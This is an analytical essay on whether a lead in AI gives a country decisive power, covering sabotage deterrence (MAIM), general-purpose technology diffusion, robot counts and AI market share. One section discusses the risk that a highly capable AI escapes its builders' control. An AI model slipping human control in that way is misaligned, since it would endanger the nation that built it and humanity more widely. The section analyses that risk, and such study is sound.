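The events of 2026 are weak evidence about superintelligence. Passing a threshold in a test is much easier than disabling a defended military network, and the AI of 2026 is far less capable than the systems Aschenbrenner has in mind. A two-year lead over an opponent with no comparable AI to defend itself might turn out very differently. The events are mainly evidence against the idea that a few months' lead in a dangerous capability turns into power more or less automatically.

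### Could the leader outproduce everyone?

The economic route is slower but needs no surprise attack. Aschenbrenner expects AI research to lead to robots, which would then build more robot factories, and the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year. He writes that within at most a decade its output would "trounce" that of the countries behind. The same factories could make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, so the leader could win through quantity as well as better technology.

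Compound growth could plausibly give the leader decisive power if it keeps its AI to itself. If its economy grew by 30 percent a year and its rival's by 5 percent, the ratio between the two economies would rise by about 24 percent a year and be 8.5 times its starting value after ten years. But if the rival got equivalent AI seven months later and then grew just as fast, the ratio would rise by only about 13 percent in total. The argument therefore depends on the leader being able to keep its rival from getting equivalent AI.

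The answer also depends on robots. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that robotics has progressed slowly compared with the rest of AI, which is a reason to doubt that the leader could soon produce overwhelming numbers of weapons. They cite Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and concluded that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. China now installs nine times as many industrial robots as the United States. Even if US installations doubled every year and China's stayed flat, the United States would need a little over three years to match China's.

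An advocate can reply that AI doesn't have to wait for robots, because it could direct human workers in existing factories, redesign products to be easier to make, and shorten the engineering of new plants. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling without an agreement to slow down. Skeptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Machine tools, power lines and chip plants take time to build even when the engineering is finished, and a country that already has more of them has more for its AI to improve.

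Even a huge economic advantage might not give the leading country control over a nuclear-armed rival. The American economy is hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has failed to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Economic dominance would let the leader pay for the sensors and interceptors that a disarming strike needs, and it would win allies and customers. But the leader would still have to overcome its rival's nuclear deterrent to achieve full dominance.

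### Could the leader stop others from catching up?

Several of these objections assume that the rival soon gets similar AI. The leader might try to prevent that. Amadori and colleagues describe this as the last step of the dominance doctrine, in which the leader uses threats or force to shut down every other AI program and make its position permanent. Aschenbrenner hopes for a gentler version. Once an American victory was clear, the United States would offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for rules on safety and nonproliferation. His model is the nuclear nonproliferation system, which rested on American power.

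Disabling a rival's AI program seems easier than disabling its nuclear arsenal, because the data centers that train leading models are harder to hide than submarines. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say these data centers are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A leader wouldn't need superintelligence to attack data centers or block hardware, but if the rival had nuclear weapons, the leader would have to keep its attacks below the level that would provoke their use.

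The history of nuclear weapons suggests that even a large lead may not be decisive. The United States had a monopoly on them from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the technology writer Dan Wang, who thinks China would probably follow closely if American companies achieved superintelligence. Wang says that unless the advantage was decisive immediately, it isn't obvious that the United States could keep its monopoly any better than it did with the bomb. Roggeveen replies that being first mattered enormously in 1945, when the bomb ended a world war, but that it is less clear how much coming second mattered during the Cold War. A country that expects a short, existential fight should therefore value a temporary monopoly far more than one that expects decades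 of rivalry.

The rival has the same option, and more reason to use it early. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind racing also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would let one country disarm all the others, China has to treat an American project as a threat to its existence and act before it succeeds. Secrecy doesn't solve this, because China can keep pace if its spies get into the project and has more reason to attack if they can't. Most AI companies appear to be vulnerable to such spying, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put them at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 keeps out the most capable states.

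Katzke and Futerman describe three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China could fail to notice the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have little reason to race. The United States could hide its progress, which is difficult when a project needs vast amounts of electricity and hardware. Or China could believe it had a good chance of winning, but then the two countries would be nearly level, with no comfortable American lead.

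In a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks and colleagues try to turn the incentive to attack into a source of stability. Any country that made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage it. They would start with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and if necessary physically attack data centers. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of stopping the project before it is finished. The threat would therefore have some effect even without proof of who carried out the sabotage.

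Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives a country little reason to stop its project, because it would lose about as much by giving the project up as by having it sabotaged. David Abecassis thinks fully automated AI research could lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years, and that sabotage is useful even against a country that races anyway, because that country must spend resources protecting itself. The second reply is a good defense of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but in making it they partly give up the claim that the threat would prevent one.

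Their proposed trigger is also hard to observe. They would treat fully autonomous AI research by a large fleet of AI systems as a clear reason for disruption. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew quickly in 2026, but no point in that growth looked like a threshold that a foreign government could identify. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence can work with vague limits, as it does for cyberattacks on power grids. That may be so, but research is automated gradually inside a company, whereas an attack on a power grid is a distinct act.

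It isn't certain that anyone would attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless work in data centers, especially while many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that visible signs of an intelligence explosion could persuade a government to take a similar risk. Covert sabotage therefore seems more likely than a missile strike. Like Stuxnet, it would probably delay a project without ending it, but a delay could decide a race in which months mattered.

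### Would the leader control its own system?

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that people who believe AI could give a decisive advantage should worry more about losing control of it. An AI that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it. For a country to gain such an advantage before rivals could respond, its AI would have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop new methods of control.

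A government could understand this and race anyway. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders believe there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, because China would then either dominate them or lose control itself. A government that cared only about its own survival would build it, even though losing control might mean human extinction.

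Both governments could avoid that choice by holding back, but whether they would want to depends on how much sole possession is worth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. A country gets 4 points if it alone races, 3 if neither does, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival races. Lowering the value of a two-sided race to 1, to allow for its dangers, doesn't change either country's best move. Katzke and Futerman instead give each country 10 points if both hold back and only 2 to a country that races alone, so each would prefer restraint as long as it trusted the other to do the same. The numbers are illustrative, but the disagreement is over whether racing alone beats mutual restraint. It does only if the winner can turn its lead into dominance, keep control of its AI and avoid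 a war on the way.

Aschenbrenner sees the risk of losing control of AI as another reason to get far ahead. He argues that a country with a two-year lead could pause to make its systems safe, while one with a two-month lead would have no margin. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would wait and Washington would care enough about safety to use the time. Using a lead for safety would also leave less of it for gaining power over the rival. Aschenbrenner suggests that the leader might need to delay for six months during an intelligence explosion, which would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead.

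## What counts if AI spreads like earlier general-purpose technologies?

A country that races for a decisive advantage is betting that better AI will make it more powerful within a few years. Steam power, electricity and computers took decades to have their full effect, and the countries that gained most from them did not always lead in inventing them. Political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* bases a theory of great-power competition on this record. If AI follows the same pattern, a seven-month lead in the best models is a poor predictor of which country will be stronger in 2050.

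### Leading industries or wide use?

Most earlier writers on the subject looked for "leading sectors", the new and fast-growing industries of each era, such as cotton textiles, chemicals or consumer electronics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers have become hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A country that dominates such an industry earns large profits while its rivals are still learning, which it can spend on military and political strength. The gains come early and mostly from a few industries.

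Ding thinks the technologies that matter most don't work this way. He told The Wire China that a general-purpose technology keeps improving for a long time and needs other inventions to fit it to each industry. In a 2024 podcast interview, The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, he says AI could change how electric vehicles are designed, built and driven, whereas better electric vehicles would do little for AI.

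A general-purpose technology takes time to raise productivity because each industry has to adapt it to its own work, and the gains are spread over the whole economy instead of a few industries. Ding also doubts that any country can keep such a technology to itself. He therefore expects the advantage to go to the country that spreads it most widely, which depends mainly on how many people can adapt it. In his book he writes that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most". Universities and training programs produce these engineers, and engineering disciplines turn best practice into standard methods that less expert people can follow.

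In his Senate intelligence committee testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) acknowledged that the country that pioneers a method has a head start in adopting it, and that foreign inventions are hard to absorb without the know-how of the people who developed them. But he also cited an estimate that 93 percent of productivity gains in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. A country has to be close enough to the frontier to learn from it, and a follower seven months behind probably is.

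### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tests the two accounts on three periods. Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands between about 1780 and 1840. In the leading-sector account, the cause was cotton textiles, the fastest-growing industry of the time. Ding credits the slower spread of iron machinery through the rest of the economy. France was producing many of the major breakthroughs too, so he looks for Britain's advantage among its machinists and early mechanical engineers, who could put the new machines to work in many trades. Some of them learned from night lectures at mechanics' institutes, but most of those institutes opened only in the 1820s, so they can't explain the first forty years of Britain's lead.

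Ding asks how technology would have produced British leadership if technology was the driving force. In a podcast by ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said he was not offering a complete explanation of Britain's rise.

Between 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain in productivity as well as size. Germany had the most celebrated chemical industry, and American universities sent their best chemistry students there for doctorates. According to Ding, the United States won through machine tools and interchangeable parts, which let factories assemble sewing machines, bicycles and many other products without fitting each piece by hand. Land-grant universities trained mechanical engineers across the country. This is strong evidence against the idea that the best science brings the strongest economy, since the two were in different countries. It is weaker evidence that engineering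 skills made the difference, because the United States also had abundant coal and ore and a very large home market.

The last case, from about 1960 to 2000, is Japan's failure to overtake the United States economically. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that the American policy establishment feared in the 1980s that Japan would become the leading economic power through industries such as consumer electronics and semiconductors. Ding told The New Bazaar that Japanese productivity rose from around 30 percent of the American level to within 5 percent of it. Then it stalled, while the United States had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

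In Ding's account, Japan led in making electronic goods but lagged in using computers, especially in services. Its education ministry tried to set the software curriculum centrally and concentrated resources in a few centers of excellence. American universities designed their own courses, and the United States could hire software engineers from the rest of the world. In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, a ChinaTalk interview first published in 2023, Ding said that fiscal and monetary policy mattered as well.

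Ding has some evidence from outside the three cases. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country, but its planned economy was bad at getting the results into ordinary businesses. A study he cites found that signs of spreading knowledge, such as the number of books published on a technology, tracked later productivity growth better than research spending and patents did. The book also tests, in a larger group of countries, whether those with broader training in software engineering use computers more widely.

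### Why factories took forty years to benefit from electricity

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, apply a similar view of history to AI. They use "normal" for technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet, in contrast to the view of AI as a separate, humanlike species. A review in the legal journal Jotwell predicted "constructive misinterpretation" of the word. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have very large effects, but over decades.

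*AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages that people often run together. Narayanan illustrated them in slides for a World Bank conference. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build applications with it, such as a code editor that writes part of the program. People start to adopt the applications, for example to make simple apps of their own. Finally, organizations and habits adapt to what has become possible. Benchmark scores measure progress in invention, so they can rise quickly while the other three stages hardly move.

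Factory electrification shows why adaptation can take the longest. In a typical large nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine turned an iron shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts connected the shaft to each machine, so owners had to put the machines where the belts could reach them. The engine had to turn the whole system even if only a few machines were working.

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Many factory owners who bought electric motors replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little about the work. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories.

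The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of production, in single-story buildings with room for overhead cranes. Workers could also stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually meant a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still made money. The change also required cheap power from large utilities, architects who understood the new layout, and workers with different training. Electric motors supplied about half of factory power by around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose sharply during the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's station opened.

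The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay in 1990, when economists were puzzling over Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The boom of the 1990s came soon afterwards. A company that lets its staff draft memos with a chatbot but keeps the same meetings, approvals and job descriptions may be like the factory owner who replaced the steam engine but kept the belts.

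Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and institutions limit how fast hospitals, for instance, can hand decisions over to it. In their May 2025 follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone*, they denied that there is any "capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". If they are right, the United States would not gain a sudden advantage by reaching a particular level of capability before China.

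### Military power

Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the same reasoning to war in *Engines of Power* (2023). They argue that a general-purpose technology affects armed forces in many ways at once, after a long delay, and partly by making the whole economy more productive. The advantage goes to militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. Their main example is electricity, which changed war in stages. Armies were using the telegraph by the 1850s, navies took up wireless around 1900, and radar arrived only in the 1930s.

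Ding told the Senate that a military may be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to adopt it throughout its branches. An army with the best AI model would be in this position if few of its officers trusted the model or knew how to use it.

He also told the senators that his argument applies less to military power than to economic growth, and that in military matters it may be right to focus on who innovates first. Some weapons don't need to spread widely to be effective. The United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945 without having retrained its army or reorganized its industry around nuclear physics. AI for logistics, maintenance or intelligence analysis probably resembles electricity, since thousands of units would have to change how they work. AI for hacking is closer to the bomb, because one small organization could use it against many targets. The history of general-purpose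 technologies therefore gives little reason to dismiss the fear of a sudden cyber advantage, which has to be judged on other grounds.

### Are three cases enough?

Three periods of industrial history can't establish a general law, especially when the United States is the winner in two of them. It was large, rich in resources and open to immigrants in both, so its success fits many theories. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews with a reply by Ding, raises several of these difficulties.

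One reviewer, the political scientist David Kang, thinks Japan was too small to overtake the United States. He calculates that it would have needed about three times the American income per person to match the American economy. Ding answers that Japan was a serious challenger by a measure that combines size and efficiency. In the early 1990s, Japan's income per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output 71 percent.

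Those two numbers are inconsistent. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and a country with half the people and 85 percent of the income per person would have an economy about 42 percent as large. The 71 percent probably reflects the very strong yen of those years. Ding can still argue that Japan might have become the more efficient economy, which is the outcome his theory is mainly about. But Kang is right that better use of computers would not have made Japan's economy the larger one. Population doesn't limit China in the same way, because it has four times as many people as the United States.

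Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding takes the problem seriously, and often recalls that in 2003 an American official said nanotechnology's potential rose to "near biblical proportions", though few people talk about it now. But he argues that patents offer an early clue. Patents that cite machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of fields than those that cite biotechnology patents. By this test AI looks general-purpose, though the test doesn't measure how quickly AI will spread.

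The measure of skills is a bigger problem. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want to know beforehand which kinds of education and training will work, because otherwise the only proof that the training was good would be that the technology spread. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify this, because training for the same purpose has taken different forms over time, from night lectures to computer science degrees.

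For AI, Ding counts the universities with at least one researcher who has a paper at a leading conference. He counted 159 in the United States and 29 in China in his 2023 testimony, and gave figures of around 400 and 100 in the ChinaTalk interview. The United States is well ahead either way, and he concludes that it is better placed to spread AI. But the totals depend heavily on how he counts, and having one researcher with a conference paper is only indirect evidence that a university can train hundreds of engineers for ordinary companies.

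### A billion users and a fifth of firms

More than a billion people now use ChatGPT every week, less than four years after OpenAI released it, which suggests that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did. But only about a fifth of American firms told the Census Bureau in July 2026 that they used AI, which supports the view that businesses will adopt it gradually, as they did earlier general-purpose technologies.

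ChatGPT spread quickly because the basic version is free and people already had the phones and internet connections they needed to use it. In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar objection to a study that found generative AI spreading faster than personal computers had. They argued that the comparison ignored the price of a computer and how many hours people used each technology. Counts of weekly users also miss this difference in hours, because they include people who ask a chatbot only one question a week.

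For firms, Ding prefers a measure that economic historians have used for electricity and computers. It is the time between a technology reaching 1 percent adoption in an early industry and 50 percent in the typical industry. In 2018 fewer than 3 percent of American companies told the Census Bureau that they were using or testing machine learning. The ratio of users to non-users grew about eightfold over the next eight years. If that growth rate is constant, as it is on the usual S-shaped adoption curve, 1 percent of American firms would have used AI in about 2014 and half would use it by about the end of 2031, so the whole process would take roughly eighteen years.

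This check is rough, because the Census question has changed and Ding's measure counts industries, not firms. It suggests that AI is spreading faster than electricity did, but still over many years, and seven months is about 3 percent of eighteen years. The firm figures could understate or overstate AI use. Most American firms are small, and the Census Bureau finds more use among large ones, so more than a fifth of employees work at a firm that uses AI. But a firm may report using AI when only one employee does. The share of factory power that came from electric motors was a much better measure of how far electricity had changed production, and there is no equally good figure for AI.

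When a ChinaTalk host pointed out that software can be copied at almost no cost, Ding said his prediction that diffusion would take several decades might be "a bit outdated in a software-based world". He then defended it, saying researchers had found that diffusion times had fallen only slightly and were still on the order of multiple decades.

Critics of *AI as Normal Technology* think that people will bypass slow institutions. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2025 that professionals were already using chatbots in medicine and law without waiting for anyone to redesign their workplaces. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Alexander's point is more substantial, because an office worker can use a chatbot at work without the employer knowing, whereas a factory worker in 1900 could not bring in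 an electric motor. This shortens adoption, but it is less clear whether it also shortens adaptation, since an employee who secretly saves an hour a day can't reorganize the department.

### What if AI does the skilled work?

Ding's theory depends on engineers being scarce. Britain, the United States and Japan differed in how many engineers they could train, and training takes years. If AI could do the engineer's job of fitting a general model to a particular business, a country's supply of such engineers would depend on how many chips it had to run them. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it might replace workers quickly and drive its own diffusion. Ding's reply to the reviews covers politics, Japan and policy, but not this question.

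He came closer to an answer in The New Bazaar interview. He called it reasonable to think that AI might speed up AI research, but he expected that people would still have to monitor and deploy the systems and that organizations would still have to adapt. He also accepted that adopting AI agents might depend more on communicating well, creativity or a knowledge of the humanities than on engineering skills. This would make the theory more flexible but harder to test, because almost any national strength could then count as the right skill.

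AI companies offer some early evidence. AI took over most of Anthropic's coding in less than two years, so one kind of skilled work can be automated much faster than factories changed their motors. But even at a company full of experts, Claude's sessions spend most of their time waiting for a person, much as Ding would expect. An ordinary insurer or hospital has fewer experts, older computer systems and more regulators.

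New companies may matter more than old ones for spreading AI. During electrification, a new factory could adopt the better layout from the start, while an old one had to tear out its shafts. An AI-based software or translation company can open in weeks and take customers from established rivals without persuading those rivals to change. This is much harder in hospitals, construction or elder care, where a new competitor needs licenses, buildings and staff. Japan's experience in the 1990s is a warning, since its excellent electronics companies could not make up for slow progress in the rest of the economy.

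If AI did remove the shortage of skills, diffusion would depend more on access to good models and the chips to run them. The US lead in computing power would then help the country spread AI at home as well as improve its models. A strategist could therefore expect AI to spread gradually, as Ding does, and still put a high value on the models and computing power usually associated with the race to AGI.

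In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They qualified their argument that November in a joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose widely read scenario has AI research accelerating itself within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be one if companies built and deployed it soon. They still disagreed about how likely companies were to do so. On this view, the fact that only a fifth of American firms use AI in 2026 is no evidence against an early AGI, because both groups expected adoption to look normal beforehand. It would be more telling if ordinary companies began handing whole departments to AI without years of redesign.

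## Adoption, manufacturing or world market share: which form of diffusion counts?

Someone who expects AI to spread over decades has little reason to care about a seven-month lead in models, but must choose something else to watch. Jeffrey Ding would watch how widely a country's businesses use AI productively. Writers worried about American factories would watch the capacity to make robots and other goods with AI. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, White House AI advisers in 2025, wanted American technology to run most of the world's AI systems.

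A country can do well on one form of diffusion and badly on another. When an American insurer uses a Chinese model to handle claims, AI adoption in the United States rises, American manufacturing does not benefit, and American companies' share of the market for models falls.

### Adoption at home

Ding argues from history that a general-purpose technology makes a country richer, and in time more powerful, when ordinary businesses in many industries use it well. The best indicator would be the gain in output per hour that AI brings to each industry. Reliable figures for this don't exist for either country, so most people rely on estimates of how many individuals or organizations use AI. CSIS adds a McKinsey survey to the SAS and Microsoft estimates, and the three differ on which country leads. The table replaces CSIS's Microsoft figures with newer ones from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion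 Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations "using GenAI" | 65% | 83% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents who regularly use AI for work | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Microsoft, first quarter of 2026 | People aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product | 31.3% | 16.4% |

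The figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. An organization can report using generative AI when only one team has a chatbot, so countries where many companies have at least started score higher on the SAS question. In the same survey, American organizations were slightly ahead on the stricter question of whether they had "fully implemented" AI, which is closer to what Ding cares about.

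McKinsey found that overall AI use was nearly equal in Greater China and North America, but people used it differently. In Greater China, 25 percent of respondents regularly used AI for work alone and 31 percent for both work and personal purposes, compared with 15 and 42 percent in North America.

According to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), Microsoft estimates the number of AI users from anonymous activity data on more than a billion Windows devices rather than from a survey. It then adjusts for other devices, internet access and population. A person who tried a chatbot once in the quarter counts as a user. The denominator includes farmers, students and people without jobs, so the Chinese figure is lower than a survey of companies would give. China could therefore have more organizations experimenting with AI but a smaller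 share of its people using it.

Microsoft's estimate for China is also less certain than its estimate for the United States. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China. Microsoft estimates that use rose by only 0.1 percentage points in China in the first quarter of 2026, the smallest gain of any economy in its table, and by 3 points in the United States. Chinese use may have stalled, but it seems more likely that Microsoft is missing some of it.

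Even a perfect count of users would not show how much they accomplish with AI. The comparison also depends on whether one uses total users or their share of the population. CSIS calculated from Microsoft's earlier figures that about 150 million working-age Chinese used AI, compared with 58 million Americans. The total matters to a company that wants customers or data, but the share is a better guide to how much AI could raise a country's average productivity.

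Ding has long thought that China is weaker at adopting technology than at inventing it. In his 2023 Senate testimony, he called this a "diffusion deficit." He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups. China's average world rank on indicators of innovation, such as the research spending of top companies, was 13.8, close to the US average of 11.9. Its average rank on indicators of the capacity to spread new technology, such as links between businesses and universities, was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the US. Chinese companies had also been slow to adopt cloud computing, smart sensors and industrial software, though Ding treated mobile payments and high-speed rail as exceptions.

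That evidence is old, and much of it concerns the conditions for adoption rather than adoption itself. His data on cloud use came from 2018 and his ranking of access to digital technology from 2017, years before ChatGPT. He also used his own judgment to sort the indicators into the two groups. Some of his testimony to the senators about language models is out of date too. He quoted an article he wrote with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, in which they said that China trailed its rivals in these models by "years, not months."

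Cheap open-weight models are the best reason to think the deficit may have shrunk. In 2023 Ding saw an "implementation gap" in China, because language models cost too much for small and medium-sized businesses to use. Chinese developers have since published models that businesses can download and run for far less than the leading American models cost. This removes one obstacle, but a small factory still needs someone who can connect the model to its orders and machines. American businesses can download the same models, so low prices help adoption in both countries.

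Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, go much further and say that China may already be years ahead in deployment. They report that only 40 percent of American and European companies have built AI into their work, but give no matching figure for China. Their specific examples are stronger, such as China's 18 fully automated port terminals. The evidence on overall AI use slightly favors the United States, but not by enough to settle which country uses AI more.

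### Robots and factories

Klaassen and McDonald expect China to benefit more from AI for a different reason, its larger manufacturing output. They think the United States became the leading technological power in the twentieth century by combining research with domestic manufacturing, and that moving production to Asia deprived American engineers of the lessons they used to learn on the factory floor. China has about 105 million manufacturing workers, compared with 13 million in the United States. If AI improves machines mainly as they are used, Chinese engineers will have many more chances to improve them. Large factories would also matter in a long war and in Aschenbrenner's scenario of robots building robots.

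The usual indicator is the number of industrial robots, which the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) publishes every year. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that in 2025 Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots, 59 percent of the world total, while American factories installed almost 38,500. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 percent of the robots installed in China. At the end of 2024 China had 2,027,000 robots at work, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), about five times the 393,700 in the United States reported in IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025).

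Totals partly reflect the size of Chinese manufacturing, so many writers prefer robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. For years this figure seemed to show that Chinese factories were more automated than American ones. The IFR put China at 470 in 2023 and the United States at 295. But ameliakmichael's Substack post *China's Robot Density is Overstated* worked backward from the published numbers and found that the IFR must have assumed a Chinese manufacturing workforce of only about 37 million, close to an official count that left out private and rural companies. A 2023 census found 105 million workers, which would make the density 167.

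The IFR has since changed its estimate. It now gives China 166 robots per 10,000 workers in 2024, 22nd in the world, and the United States 307, 8th. That 166 is so close to 167 is partly a coincidence, because 166 is for a year when China had about 270,000 more robots. It implies a workforce of roughly 122 million, about what the census gives if the self-employed are included. Either way, the old claim was wrong by a factor of almost three. Klaassen and McDonald repeated it in January 2026, saying that China had passed Germany and Japan in robot density, though this is inconsistent with the figure of 105 million workers in the same article.

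Together, the new figures give a fairer picture than the totals or the densities alone. If workforces were the size implied by the IFR's 2024 numbers, factories in both countries installed about 30 robots per 10,000 workers in 2025. But many robots installed in the United States replace old ones. American factories installed 34,200 robots in 2024, while the number at work rose by only about 11,500. Robot density grew that year by 17 percent in China and 4 percent in the United States. At those rates, China would catch up in a little over five years.

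Whether to use the total or the density depends on why the robots matter. A government that fears a long war should look at totals, because a country with five times as many robots can probably make more drones and missiles even if its workers are less productive. Ding's argument is about productivity, so density is more relevant to it. In 2023 he listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese companies had been slow to adopt, and the corrected density supports him for that period. China has installed robots quickly since then, so he may not be right for much longer.

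Many of these robots use no AI, and a factory can use AI to schedule production or inspect goods without buying any robots. Manufacturing also employs fewer than one in ten American workers, so the robot figures leave out most of the economy. Someone who accepts Ding's account of why Japan stalled in the 1990s would worry about China's robots only if its hospitals, shops and offices adopted AI too.

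### Share of the world's AI

In a speech in June 2025, reported by MeriTalk, Sacks said that "diffusion" had been "a dirty word" in Washington and that diffusion was how technology companies win. He meant the spread of American technology abroad. He said the United States would have won if its technology made up "say, 80 percent of global compute" in five years. In September 2025, Krishnan said that "the metric is market share," according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

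This view makes most sense if no company or country is about to pull far ahead. Sacks wrote in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong," and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main point to be that a single dominant frontier model now looked unlikely. If several companies have similar models, the one with the most customers earns the most money to spend on its next model, and developers build their products to work with it. Governments that depend on a country's technology may also be slower to oppose that country.

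CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* compares AI infrastructure to the Suez Canal. Britain opposed building the canal but bought Egypt's 44 percent shareholding in 1875, after the canal had become essential to British trade. The comparison fits data centers and networks best because they are expensive to replace. The Chinese company Huawei offers governments packages that include chips, data centers, cloud services, software, training and maintenance. A ministry that buys the whole package may find it hard to switch suppliers, even if better chips are available elsewhere.

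Sacks counted computing power, while Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Krishnan acknowledged that this would be difficult, especially for Chinese systems. A data center in Indonesia that runs a Chinese model on American chips would count as American under Sacks's measure, but as Chinese under Krishnan's if tokens were attributed to the model that produced them.

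By Sacks's measure, the United States may have been winning when he spoke. According to Segal's figures, it already had 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance. If clusters in third countries ran mainly on American chips, American technology accounted for more than 80 percent.

China looks much stronger by token counts. OpenRouter found that Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2 percent of its tokens in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30 percent in 2025, and averaged 13 percent for the year, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. By July 2026, Chinese models held the top five places by weekly tokens, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported. Among American companies using the service, the Chinese share of tokens was about 60 percent, up from less than 10 percent a year earlier, according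 to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

OpenRouter's customers are not typical, though. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) says, without giving a method for its estimate, that the service carries only 1 to 2 percent of the world's tokens and attracts people who like open models. If that is roughly right, 60 percent of OpenRouter's tokens would be about 1 percent of the world's. Chinese models' true share is surely higher, if only because it includes use inside China.

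Tokens also differ greatly in price. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 12 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter and roughly half of the spending, so its tokens cost about seven times as much on average as everyone else's. Spending is the better measure for someone who values market share because revenue pays for research. Someone who cares about influence might prefer tokens, but heavy use doesn't mean dependence. OpenRouter is designed to make switching models easy, and a developer who chose a Chinese model because it was cheap can leave as soon as a cheaper American one appears.

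Use abroad is closer to what Sacks and Krishnan have in mind than use by American developers. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* found that DeepSeek was doing well in Russia, Iran, Cuba, Belarus and parts of Africa, helped by partnerships with Huawei. The leading American AI companies don't offer their services in Russia, Iran, Cuba or Belarus, so Chinese success there is weak evidence that customers prefer Chinese models. The African markets are more informative, because American companies can compete in most of them.

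### When one goal gets in the way of another

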